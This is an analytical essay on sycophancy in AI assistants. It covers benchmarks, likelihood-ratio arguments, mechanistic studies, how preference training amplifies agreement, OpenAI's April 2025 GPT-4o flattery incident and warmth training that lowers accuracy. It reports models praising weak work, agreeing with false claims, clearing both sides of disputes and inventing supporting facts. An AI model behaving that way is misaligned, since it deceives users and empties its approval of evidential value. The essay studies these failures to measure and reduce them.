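Researchers can compare how often an assistant approves of good and bad work over thousands of cases, although a regulator would struggle to prove that any one compliment was undeserved. The total number of agreements isn't enough to show whether approval depends on merit. Suppose 900 of 1,000 claims are true, and two assistants each agree with 900 claims. The first agrees with all the true claims and none of the false ones. The second agrees with 810 true claims and 90 false ones, which is 90% of each, so its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that a claim is true.

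A study that gives only the rate of undeserved approval still puts a ceiling on what the approval can be worth. The rate of deserved approval can't be above 100%, so

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (rate of undeserved approval)

An assistant that praises half of all bad stories can't have a ratio above 2, even if it praises every good one.

When a dispute has no agreed answer to score against, researchers can present it from opposite sides and see whether the assistant supports whoever is asking.

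### Both sides of one conflict

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers judge whether they were at fault. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which describes the first version of the benchmark, used 2,000 posts by people the forum had blamed. Eight models cleared an average of 42% of these people, ranging from 18% to 65%. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often a model clears blameless people as blamed ones, is therefore at most about 2.4 at the average rate and 1.5 for the most lenient model. Calculating the actual ratio would also require the share of blameless people whom the models cleared.

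A model that clears someone whom Reddit blamed may be flattering them, or it may have more lenient standards. To tell which, the researchers took 1,591 posts in which Reddit had cleared the narrator and had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other party's point of view. They then asked eleven models for a one-word verdict on each version. A model with consistent standards should normally clear only one of the two narrators. On average, the models cleared both in 48% of the conflicts. The share was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for the smallest Llama model.

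If a user and a friend quarrel and each privately asks the same assistant who was at fault, an assistant that would clear them both gives neither of them any reason to change their mind. The user doesn't know whether the assistant would also clear the friend. But an assistant that clears both sides in 48% of conflicts must clear at least 48% of the people at fault, so it is at most 2.1 times as likely to say "you did nothing wrong" to someone in the right as to someone at fault. A user who thought they had an even chance of being in the right could raise that to 68% at most. Both figures are lower if the assistant sometimes blames both sides or clears only the wrong one.

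Those models date from 2025 or earlier. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) repeated the test in spring 2026 with 1,000 of the conflicts and four newer models. They tested each model through both the programming interface that developers use and the website that the public uses.

| Model | Both sides cleared, developers' interface | Both sides cleared, public website | Highest possible likelihood ratio on the website |
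| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% | 2.6 |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% | 2.3 |

Three of the four models cleared both sides much more often on the website than through the developers' interface. A review that Klem and Peters cite found that 96% of 113 sycophancy studies relied mainly on that interface, so those studies may have tested a stricter assistant than the one people talk to. DeepSeek's model cleared both sides less often on the website. Klem and Peters suggest that a Chinese emphasis on social harmony may be part of the reason, but it is hard to see why that would affect only the website.

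The study can't show what caused the gaps, but hidden instructions on the websites may be one cause. OpenAI has promised not to use such instructions to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity, so it would be worth knowing why ChatGPT's figure more than doubled.

The both-sides test has weaknesses of its own. A model that finds nobody at fault has to clear both narrators, even if it isn't flattering them. Wang's *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* found that 52% of the rewritten stories had lost important details, and that using only the faithful ones lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points. If the same correction applied to the average of 48%, the ceiling on the likelihood ratio would rise from 2.1 to 2.9. Still, people who are at fault also leave out important details when they tell their side. An assistant given only their version may clear them without flattering them,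 and its verdict is worth just as little to them.

Warmth is even weaker evidence of who is right. On its website, ChatGPT-5.3 validated the feelings or perspective of 96% of the people whom Reddit had blamed, so this validation can be at most 1.04 times as likely for someone in the right as for someone in the wrong. This is no reason to avoid comforting people who are in the wrong. *FIGS* (2026) criticizes ELEPHANT for counting warmth toward sycophancy, and reports that deliberately cold replies passed ELEPHANT's measures but mostly failed a test of whether the validation suited the situation. This criticism doesn't apply to the both-sides verdicts, because they contain no warmth.

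### Claims with a right answer

Agreement with a factual claim is easier to score. For SycEval, a 2025 benchmark, Fanous and colleagues asked three commercial models questions about mathematics and medicine, then challenged their answers with increasingly forceful rebuttals. According to the summary in *PARROT* (2025), the overall sycophancy rate was about 58%, but most of the changes were from a wrong answer to a right one. Fanous and colleagues call these changes progressive, and changes from right to wrong regressive.

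The 58% total could come from a useful assistant or a misleading one. In an invented example, users object to 1,000 answers and a model changes 580 of them, 400 for the better and 180 for the worse. If 600 answers were wrong at first, the model accepted 67% of correct objections and 45% of mistaken ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If 800 were wrong at first, it accepted 50% of correct objections and 90% of mistaken ones, a ratio of 0.56, and a user who won the argument should become less confident of being right. Calculating the ratio requires knowing how many answers were right before anyone objected.

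*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) comes closer to giving the ratio. Across nine models and 972,000 responses, the models followed helpful nudges 1.58 times as much as harmful ones on factual questions, but only 1.04 times as much on moral questions. If these figures were likelihood ratios, agreement would raise a 50% chance of being right to 61% on a factual question and 51% on a moral one. More capable models were more selective on factual questions, but not on moral ones. The source of the pressure may also matter. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that when a model was placed among others that all gave the same answer, a wrong answer from the group did more harm than a right one did good.

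Averages also hide large differences between models. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked six commercial models to trace a small program with two counters and decide whether one of them passed a threshold. A scripted user then said, fairly confidently, that the opposite answer was right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to the user's answer 51 percentage points more often when its own first answer had been wrong than when it had been right. Since neither rate can exceed 100%, it was at least twice as likely to agree with a correct user as with a mistaken one, a likelihood ratio of at least 2. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 switched 16.5 points less often when it had been wrong. Its ratio was at most 0.84, so its agreement was weak evidence against the user.

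Sonnet showed calculation in only 15% of its replies when nobody had challenged its answer, but in 70% to 91% under four of the six civil challenges, and most of those replies reached the correct answer. When Haiku showed no calculation after the user's claim, it switched sides 98% of the time. Agreement that comes with fresh working therefore deserves more trust, but the working can also mislead. Sonnet was less likely to abandon a wrong answer after a bare challenge when the researchers had given it an earlier derivation containing an error than when they had given it only the wrong result.

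Huang and Zhang also used 240 moral dilemmas, and measured how far the user's opinion moved each model's verdict compared with asking again. GPT-5 mini's verdicts moved by 38 percentage points and Claude Opus 5's hardly at all. On average, the effect was about 40 points larger when a model's own answers had been almost evenly split than when it had always answered the same way. People often ask for a second opinion because a case is hard, and in hard cases a model is especially likely to repeat their own opinion back to them.

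### Sounding sure or unsure

Agreement also depends on the user's phrasing. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat or which job to take. The models had to answer yes or no to a neutral question ("Is Luna the better choice?"), a confident one ("Luna is the better choice, right?") and a tentative one ("Luna is the better choice, maybe?"). Parikh asked about both options in each decision so that a model's preference between them would cancel out.

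On average, the models agreed with 48% of the neutral questions, 41% of the confident ones ("right") and 68% of the tentative ones ("maybe"). All but three models agreed more with the tentative questions than with the confident ones. Since 68% is an average over both options, the models must have endorsed both in at least 36% of the decisions. Some of this is defensible, because "maybe" can be read as asking whether Luna, one of the options, *might* be better. But the gap between "maybe" and "right" was still 21 points when the question was whether to "go with" an option, where that reading matters less.

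Newer models seem to react to the form of a tag question such as "right?" more than to the user's wish for approval. Adding "right?" raised agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo but lowered it by 28 in GPT-6.1 Sol and by 39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. When a user choosing between two cat names instead wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. The effect of "right?" also depends on the neutral question used for comparison. When that question mentioned both names, models agreed with it less often, and the average effect of "right?" almost disappeared.

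None of these decisions has a right answer, so the results can't provide a likelihood ratio. But they do show that something unrelated to merit influences agreement, and a user who doesn't know about this influence can't allow for it.

### Praise for good and bad work

Vennemeyer and colleagues tested how four models praised material of known quality, including right and wrong answers to mathematics problems, moral arguments scored with a marking scheme, and grand-sounding nonsense such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". They used a formula fitted to human judgments to estimate how much praise each contribution deserved, given its quality and the user's expected ability, and compared this estimate with the praise the models gave.

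All four models praised more deserving contributions more highly. GPT-5.4's average praise score rose from 0.43 for the least deserving tenth of contributions to 1.87 for the most deserving tenth, and the other three models showed a similar pattern. This counts against the claim that an assistant's praise is completely empty. But the praise that contributions deserved rose far more, from 0.04 to 8.12, or nearly 200-fold. The exact multiple depends on the fitted formula, so it is safer to conclude that the models praised weak work too much and distinguished too little between weak and strong work.

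Average scores don't give a likelihood ratio either. A fourfold rise could mean that every good contribution got slightly stronger praise, or that a few got very strong praise and the rest got the same praise as bad ones. To interpret the word "vivid", a user would need to know how often the model gives praise that strong to good work and to bad work.

The rate of excessive praise varied widely by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave excessive praise in 0.3% of its replies about chemistry and 41.9% of those about moral reasoning, where GPT-5.4's rate was 53.9%. The models were especially likely to call ordinary contributions insightful or nuanced. The test didn't include short stories, but judging a story is more like judging a moral argument than checking a chemistry answer, so praise for stories is probably inflated too. Asking for feedback may make this worse. When the researchers added "What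 do you think?" to the same contributions, the Qwen model's rate of excessive praise rose from 20% to 38% of replies.

### Does the model have a better judgment than it gives?

An assistant that wrongly agrees with a user may have been able to answer correctly. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, selected science questions that three small open models answered correctly when asked plainly but got wrong after the user stated a wrong opinion. The models could therefore give the right answer when nobody had suggested another, but this doesn't show that they had worked it out and then withheld it when they agreed with the user.

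The researchers ran each question with and without the opinion. They then copied the model's internal activity from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer (a stage of processing) at a time, and checked whether the right answer returned. In a 32-layer Llama model, the opinion began to have an effect around layer 12, but the model didn't select an answer until about layer 17. A few attention heads, components that move information from one part of the text to another, carried the opinion in the early layers. Disabling them removed most of the false agreement and barely reduced the model's accuracy on questions without the opinion. In the other two models, more heads carried the opinion.

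The heads that later selected an answer picked out the user's wrong one. On this account, the user's opinion redirects the model before it has settled on an answer, so there may be no hidden answer to uncover. But *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier work that traced sycophancy to late layers overriding an internal answer that was already correct. Chen and colleagues also found that when the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the model's original correct answer.

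Models may therefore give in to a stated opinion and to a user simply disputing their answer in different ways. Huang and Zhang's results fit this, because how far a commercial model moved toward a stated opinion barely predicted how far it moved in response to a simple dispute.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, by Vennemeyer and colleagues, found that true and false agreement separate inside a model. A simple measurement of activity in the model's middle layers identified false agreement almost perfectly. But the models could already answer the questions in the main examples, so the measurement may be detecting that a statement is false, and it wouldn't necessarily work on a question the model can't answer. The researchers also didn't try to distinguish deserved from undeserved praise. Their method can show that a model is praising a story, which the user can already see, but not whether the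 story deserves it. Neither study examined whether an assistant's sympathy is evidence of anything, such as a disposition to help the user.

Such a reading might serve as an index, a signal that the sender can't fake, but users can't inspect the internal activity of ChatGPT or Claude. The company would have to report the reading, and it could fake the report as easily as a compliment. Outsiders can inspect an open model, but its developer might be able to train it to produce reassuring readings without reducing its flattery. Even an accurate reading would reveal only the model's own judgment. If the model rates a dull story highly, its praise is sincere in this limited sense but still misleads the user.

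### A measurement that would settle the question

Researchers don't yet agree on what to measure. Cheng and colleagues note that Gemini was the least sycophantic model in ELEPHANT but the most sycophantic in SycEval. *PARROT* describes another benchmark whose four tests correlated only weakly with one another. Experts in the survey by Ye and colleagues disagreed about which behaviors count as sycophancy.

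Many studies also use another AI to score the replies, typically without checking its scores against people's perceptions, as *Are You Sure You're Sure?* points out. Cheng and colleagues did check, and their AI judge's scores agreed well with those of trained annotators. But when Klem and Peters rechecked the same judge on newer replies, it marked 52% of them as accepting the user's framing uncritically, while two human annotators, where they agreed with each other, marked 30%. Annotators are also a limited substitute for users, because only the user knows what they wanted from the reply and what they concluded from it.

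A better test of praise would start with stories that several editors had ranked without knowing who wrote them, including many mediocre stories as well as terrible ones. Testers would submit the stories through the public website in a neutral tone and publish how often the assistant gave each level of praise to good stories and to bad ones. To test agreement, they would state true and false claims with equal confidence. To test how the assistant judges conflicts, they would report how often it cleared both sides, neither side, only the wronged party, and only the party at fault. Those rates would replace the ceiling with an actual likelihood ratio.

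The test wouldn't have to be large. In the earlier example, assistant A praised 95% of good drafts and 90% of bad ones. About 430 good and 430 bad stories would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small. Twenty of each would almost always be enough to detect the gap for assistant B, which praised 80% of good drafts and 20% of bad ones.

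## What training on human preferences does to approval

An assistant might praise 95% of good stories and 90% of bad ones. Many researchers suspect that preference training brings the two rates this close together. It can, but whether it does depends on what raters choose and how strongly the training optimizes for those choices.

### From raters' choices to a trained assistant

Preference training usually starts with a model that can already hold a conversation because it has learned from examples of good answers. Suppose a user tells this model that a landlord must return a deposit within two weeks, when the real deadline is a month. The model writes one answer that agrees and one that corrects the user, and a rater picks the one they think is better.

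From many thousands of such choices, the second model, called the reward model, learns to give each answer a score, r. In the most common version,

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher should win 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher, 88%. The reward model learns only from raters' choices, so if they pick the agreeing answer because it sounds supportive, or because they also believe in the two-week deadline, that answer will get the higher score.

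The developer then trains the assistant on these scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the model it started with. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze what would happen if this worked perfectly. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technical name for this kind of training.) The new probability of each answer would be proportional to

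old probability × e^(βr)

where β is how hard the training pushes toward high scores. Suppose the starting model agrees with the false deadline 20% of the time, and agreeing scores 1 point more than correcting. At β = 1, agreement gets a weight of 0.2 × 2.72, or 0.54, against 0.8 for the correction. The trained assistant therefore agrees 40% of the time.

### What raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known early evidence that raters favor agreement. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset in which crowd workers had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better fitted the user's views. The researchers then predicted the workers' choices from these features with 71% accuracy.

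Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer the workers preferred, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. The workers also favored truthful answers, so the data rewarded both accuracy and agreement, which conflict only when the user is wrong.

Sharma and colleagues studied the conflict between truth and agreement using 266 common misconceptions. Crowd workers usually preferred an answer that corrected the misconception and explained why over one that agreed with it persuasively, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. The workers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so the agreeing answer didn't flatter them, and they couldn't look anything up. Some of the reward for false agreement may therefore come from raters who believed the false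 answer.

The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 had a similar weakness. It scored persuasive agreement above an unexplained correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored an explained correction above agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored agreement higher 45% of the time. A developer could therefore unintentionally discourage corrections if the ones raters see lack explanations.

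More recent work suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weaker and less general than this. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three sets of human choices, including HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues had used. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer agreed with it. The figures below show, in percentage points, how often raters preferred the answer that agreed more minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less.

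| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement in the remaining cases was harmless, since an assistant ought to agree with valid claims. But in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, people strongly favored answers that endorsed invalid claims about morals and relationships. A user who wants to hear that a silent friend is entirely to blame may be looking for this kind of endorsement.

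Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, because people favor answers that match their own mistakes. The Chatbot Arena figure fits this conjecture but is a weak test of it, because the three datasets also differ in their questions, raters and rating instructions.

Even harmless choices could train a reward model to favor agreement with invalid claims. If most of the claims in a dataset are valid, the model can predict the choices fairly well by giving extra points for any agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train any models on the three datasets to test it.

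### How a bonus for agreement destroys information

An invented example shows how such a lesson would affect an assistant's agreement. Suppose that before preference training, a model agrees with 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 4.5. Now suppose the reward model gives agreement a bonus of 1, whether or not the claim is true, and rewards nothing else. The last two rows of the table are for a user who thought the claim was 50% likely to be true.

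| | Before training | Trained at β = 1 | Trained at β = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agrees with true claims | 90% | 96% | 99% |
| Agrees with false claims | 20% | 40% | 83% |
| Likelihood ratio of agreement | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Chance the claim is true, after agreement | 82% | 70% | 54% |
| Chance the claim is true, after disagreement | 11% | 6% | 3% |

Agreement with true claims had little room to rise, so most of the increase is in agreement with false ones. At β = 3, the assistant's "yes" is almost no evidence that a claim is true. Its "no" is better evidence than before, but the assistant now disagrees with only 17% of false claims.

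The model in this example can still tell true claims from false ones. The bonus multiplies its odds of agreeing by the same factor for both, about 20 at β = 3, so the odds remain 36 times as high for a true claim as for a false one. In effect, training has lowered the standard a claim must meet before the model agrees with it. A bonus for praise would work the same way.

The effect of training also depends on how often the model agreed with false claims beforehand. At β = 1, a model that began by agreeing with 1% of them would agree with fewer than 3% after training, while one that began at 20% would reach 40%. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that training barely changes a model that is already certain of its answer. This fits Huang and Zhang's finding that users' opinions had the most influence on moral dilemmas where a model's own verdicts were evenly split.

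### Does the reward really favor false agreement?

In the example, every false claim earns the same bonus. Real reward models also give points for accuracy, and if those outweigh the points for agreement, training will make false agreement rarer. Shapira and colleagues prove that false agreement increases exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. Under light training, this happens when agreeing answers have the higher average score. Under heavy training, a few agreeing or correcting answers with exceptionally high scores can determine whether false agreement increases, even if most answers of the same type score badly.

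The researchers tested how often reward models favor false agreement, using factual questions in which the user either stated a mistaken belief or challenged the model's first answer. For example, one user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and says they think it can. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to correct them. Public reward models then scored all 128.

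The reward models scored correction higher on most questions, but agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of them. On those questions, training on the scores would push a model toward agreeing with something false. The exact share is uncertain because the two sets of instructions may also have produced different styles. If the agreeing answers sounded more encouraging, the reward models may have been scoring the encouragement. All three reward models were fairly small, and companies often use much larger private ones.

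The researchers then tested whether these scores predict what happens when a developer selects for reward. They used best-of-N, in which a model writes N answers to a question and a reward model selects the one with the highest score. As N increased, false agreement became more common on questions where agreement earned a higher reward than correction, and less common where it earned a lower one. This is good evidence for the mechanism, although best-of-N only selects among a model's answers and doesn't retrain it. The researchers also found that a model agreed with false beliefs more often after reinforcement learning than before it.

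If the reward favors agreement on some questions and correction on others, its overall effect should be mixed, as Sharma and colleagues found with Claude 2. During reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to praise a text because the user said they liked it, and to repeat users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. But when the researchers used the same reward model for best-of-N selection, the selected responses repeated users' mistakes less often. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so preference training can't be its only source.

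Other studies have tried to find when in training sycophancy appears. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models rarely gave up a correct answer under a bare challenge until after post-training, the stages, including preference training, that turn a raw language model into an assistant. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that post-training mainly changes how firmly a model holds its own answer, and has much less effect on how strongly a user's claim influences it. If so, a test that only counts changed answers could make it look as if training had taught deference when it had actually weakened the model's confidence.

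#### A penalty that would cancel the bonus

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. When a user's claim is false, the developer subtracts a penalty, λ, from the score of any answer that agrees with it:

λ = (1/β) × ln(average of e^(βr) for agreeing answers / average of e^(βr) for correcting answers)

If this value is negative, the reward already favors correction and the penalty is zero. The researchers prove that this method changes the trained model less than any other way of stopping training from increasing false agreement.

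In the invented example, λ is 1, which cancels the bonus. The penalty applies only to false claims, so training at β = 3 would still raise agreement with true claims to 99% but leave agreement with false ones at 20%. The likelihood ratio would be 5, slightly better than before training.

The researchers didn't test the penalty. They point to earlier work in which subtracting points for agreement did reduce sycophancy, but nobody has shown that their version preserves more of the benefits of preference training. The penalty also requires the developer to know which of the users' claims are false and to detect agreement reliably, even when it is as subtle as leaving out an objection. A model trained against an unreliable detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

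### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described how its training of a GPT-4o update went wrong. It began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and that night it changed ChatGPT's hidden instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

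On April 29, 2025, OpenAI explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". It gave a fuller account on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, writing that besides complimenting users, the model had validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

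The second account is more specific about the cause. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

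In the terms of the invented example, OpenAI had reduced the reward for accuracy relative to the bonus for agreement. The people using the buttons to rate replies had also written the questions, and Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce the most sycophancy. Someone who has just shown ChatGPT their short story is not a neutral judge of a reply that calls it vivid.

OpenAI also says that ChatGPT's memory of a user can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since found such an effect in a controlled test of 14 models. Putting a short profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21 for GPT-4o mini. The users were fictional and the questions were designed to invite agreement,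 so the effect in ordinary use could be smaller.

The tests before the release could have caught the problem but didn't. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI went with the users. It judged what they liked by their button presses, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on a test that measures approval, so OpenAI should have given the favorable result little weight against the experts' doubts.

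OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that separates the effects of the changes, and it presents its explanation as an early assessment. Still, a company has little reason to invent an account in which it overruled its own testers.

### Training for warmth

A developer may want to make an assistant friendlier without changing its verdicts. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether this is possible in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They told GPT-4o to make ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations warmer without changing the facts. They then trained five models, from a small Llama to GPT-4o itself, to imitate the rewritten replies. The models learned from these examples rather than from human preferences, so no rater rewarded them for agreeing.

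The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests. Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is above all four of these averages and so must describe particular models or conditions.)

The gap between the warm and original models widened when users gave the models a reason to be agreeable, reaching 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. It narrowed to 5.2 points when the user was deferential toward the model. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* describes a user asking whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model corrected the idea, while the warm one called it an "intriguing piece of history" and claimed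 that declassified American documents supported it.

So a user who mentions being sad about a friend's silence and then asks about the landlord is more likely to get a false "yes" from such a model, even though the sadness has nothing to do with the law on deposits.

#### Was warmth the cause?

Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The warm models kept their scores on general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models' replies were shorter than the originals', but adjusting for length reduced the average effect of warmth training only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

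Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the conclusion. They point out that the study had no neutral control, in which a model learns from the original replies with no change of tone. When they added one, training on the neutral replies did about as much damage as training on warm ones. A small Llama model's score on a test of common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% with either kind of reply. For a small DeepSeek model, the neutral replies did more damage, lowering its trivia score by 14 points compared with 5 for the warm ones. The researchers attribute most of the damage to a mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual questions.

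Both sets of results may be right. Cold replies are direct and concise, which could improve accuracy enough to hide some damage from the training itself. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations, and their models all had around 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The models in the cold control were much larger and may have been harder to damage. Running a neutral control on those larger models would help settle this.

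The objection is weaker against the finding about false beliefs. Shi and colleagues' models gave the sycophantic answer about 95% of the time on a multiple-choice test of sycophancy before any further training, so the test could hardly detect an increase. In a preliminary experiment, they also trained one small model with a reward for empathy, and it became more empathetic but less honest and worse at recalling facts. That was a single run, but it was closer to preference training than the experiments with rewritten replies were.

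A model can become warmer without becoming more compliant in every way. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training that made models both warmer and safer than the originals. The study concerned compliance with harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether the same training would stop a warm model from accepting a false deadline.

#### Warmth as a sign of reliability

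The Nature study gives people no reason to trust an assistant more because it is friendly, as they may do with other advisers. If anything, a warm manner is slight evidence of unreliability. It is only slight because, with the average increase in errors, a model that was wrong 12% of the time would be wrong about 19% of the time, so most of its warm answers would still be right.

A user also can't safely assume that the coldest assistant on the market is the most accurate, because the study compared versions of the same model, and competing assistants differ in many other ways that affect accuracy. When an assistant is warm to everybody, its tone doesn't help a user spot the wrong answers, because the right ones sound just as kind.

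### Checkable answers and written principles

Developers can avoid raters' biases by rewarding answers that a computer can check, such as solutions to math problems or code that must pass a test. If correctness earned the bonus of 1 in the invented example, training at β = 1 would raise agreement with true claims to 96% and reduce agreement with false ones to 8%, increasing the likelihood ratio from 4.5 to 11. Shapira and colleagues note that if such a reward still favored false agreement, the developer must have specified the check wrongly.

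There is some evidence that this works in practice. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites a comparison of 17 models in which training for reasoning, which often relies on checkable problems, made models more resistant to sycophancy, while training for alignment with people's preferences made them more sycophantic. But if the training questions never include a user's opinion, the model is never penalized for deferring to one. The reward would directly discourage agreement with mistaken users only if the problems included them.

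Checkable rewards also cover only part of what people ask assistants to do. Developers still need somebody's judgment to score a short story or a reply to a user whose friend has gone silent.

The usual alternative to human raters is a language model that grades answers according to written principles. Shapira and colleagues think their results support this method, since a written rule needn't inherit the raters' biases. But a written rule can introduce other biases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus, without mentioning sycophancy, to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate" the user's views, and those for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user has the facts wrong.

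The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model with 20 such sets of instructions, and other copies with instructions that favored the opposite of each value. After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time and the second 36.9%. With a neutral grader, the rate was 37.9%. The difference is small, but it was in the same direction for all 20 values and was still growing when training ended. The researchers had chosen values that seemed likely to cause trouble. With 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions.

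OpenAI's *Model Spec* already contained a principle against flattery before April 2025, and OpenAI says agreement with that document is one thing it considers when choosing reward signals. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings still helped push the model toward flattery. Even if a rule that praise must be deserved has enough weight in training, it works only if the grader can tell when praise is deserved. If the grading model overrates dull stories, the assistant will learn to overrate them too, while still following the rule as the grader applies it.

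## Do users discount praise and agreement?

A user who knows that an assistant leans toward approval can discount what it says, giving its words less weight because of their source. If everyone did this well, an assistant that praised every story would waste people's time but wouldn't mislead them. This outcome seems to follow from the emptiness view, since nobody has a reason to believe words the assistant would have produced anyway. But users need skill as well as suspicion to discount correctly, and even a perfect reasoner can get it wrong.

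### How an ideal reasoner would discount

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who follows the rules of probability exactly and starts at even odds on whether a claim is true. In each round, the user states an opinion and the chatbot, which has two relevant facts, replies. Each fact supports a true opinion 60% of the time and a false one 40% of the time. An impartial reply reports one of the two facts at random. A flattering reply gives whatever best supports the opinion the user just stated, even if the chatbot has to invent it.

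A user who knew how often the chatbot flattered could discount its support by the right amount. If it flattered in half its replies, it would support true opinions 80% of the time and false ones 70% of the time, so its support would have a likelihood ratio of 1.14, compared with 1.5 if it never flattered.

A user who doesn't know how often a chatbot flatters has to infer it from the same replies they use to judge whether their opinion is true. Suppose the user keeps stating one opinion and gets support in 60% of replies. An impartial chatbot would produce this result if the opinion were true. A chatbot that flattered in a third of its replies would produce the same result if the opinion were false, so repeating the opinion can't distinguish the two cases. Arguing the opposite side some of the time would help, because a flattering chatbot would tend to support both sides. But users in the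 simulation state the opinion they find likelier more often, so they try the other side less as they grow surer.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each rate of flattery and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of something false. When the chatbot always flattered, this happened half the time to a naive user, who took every reply as impartial, and much less often to an informed user, who knew that the chatbot might flatter but not how often. But the informed user was still significantly more likely to become falsely certain when the chatbot flattered in 10% to 50% of its replies than when it never did. The risk fell once the rate reached 60%, because heavy flattery is easy to spot and the user stopped relying on the replies. Knowing the sender's method doesn't fully protect the user, just as it doesn't fully protect the judge in Kamenica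 and Gentzkow's courtroom example.

The remaining danger is small, though. Averaged over the flattery rates that the informed user considered possible, an ideal reasoner who starts at even odds becomes 99% sure of something false in at most about one conversation in a hundred, because if it happened more often, 99% confidence would be too high. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a tiny increase matters when a product has a billion users. That is a good reason for developers to reduce flattery, but the simulation suggests that a user who discounts properly avoids most of the harm.

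#### Flattery that uses only true facts

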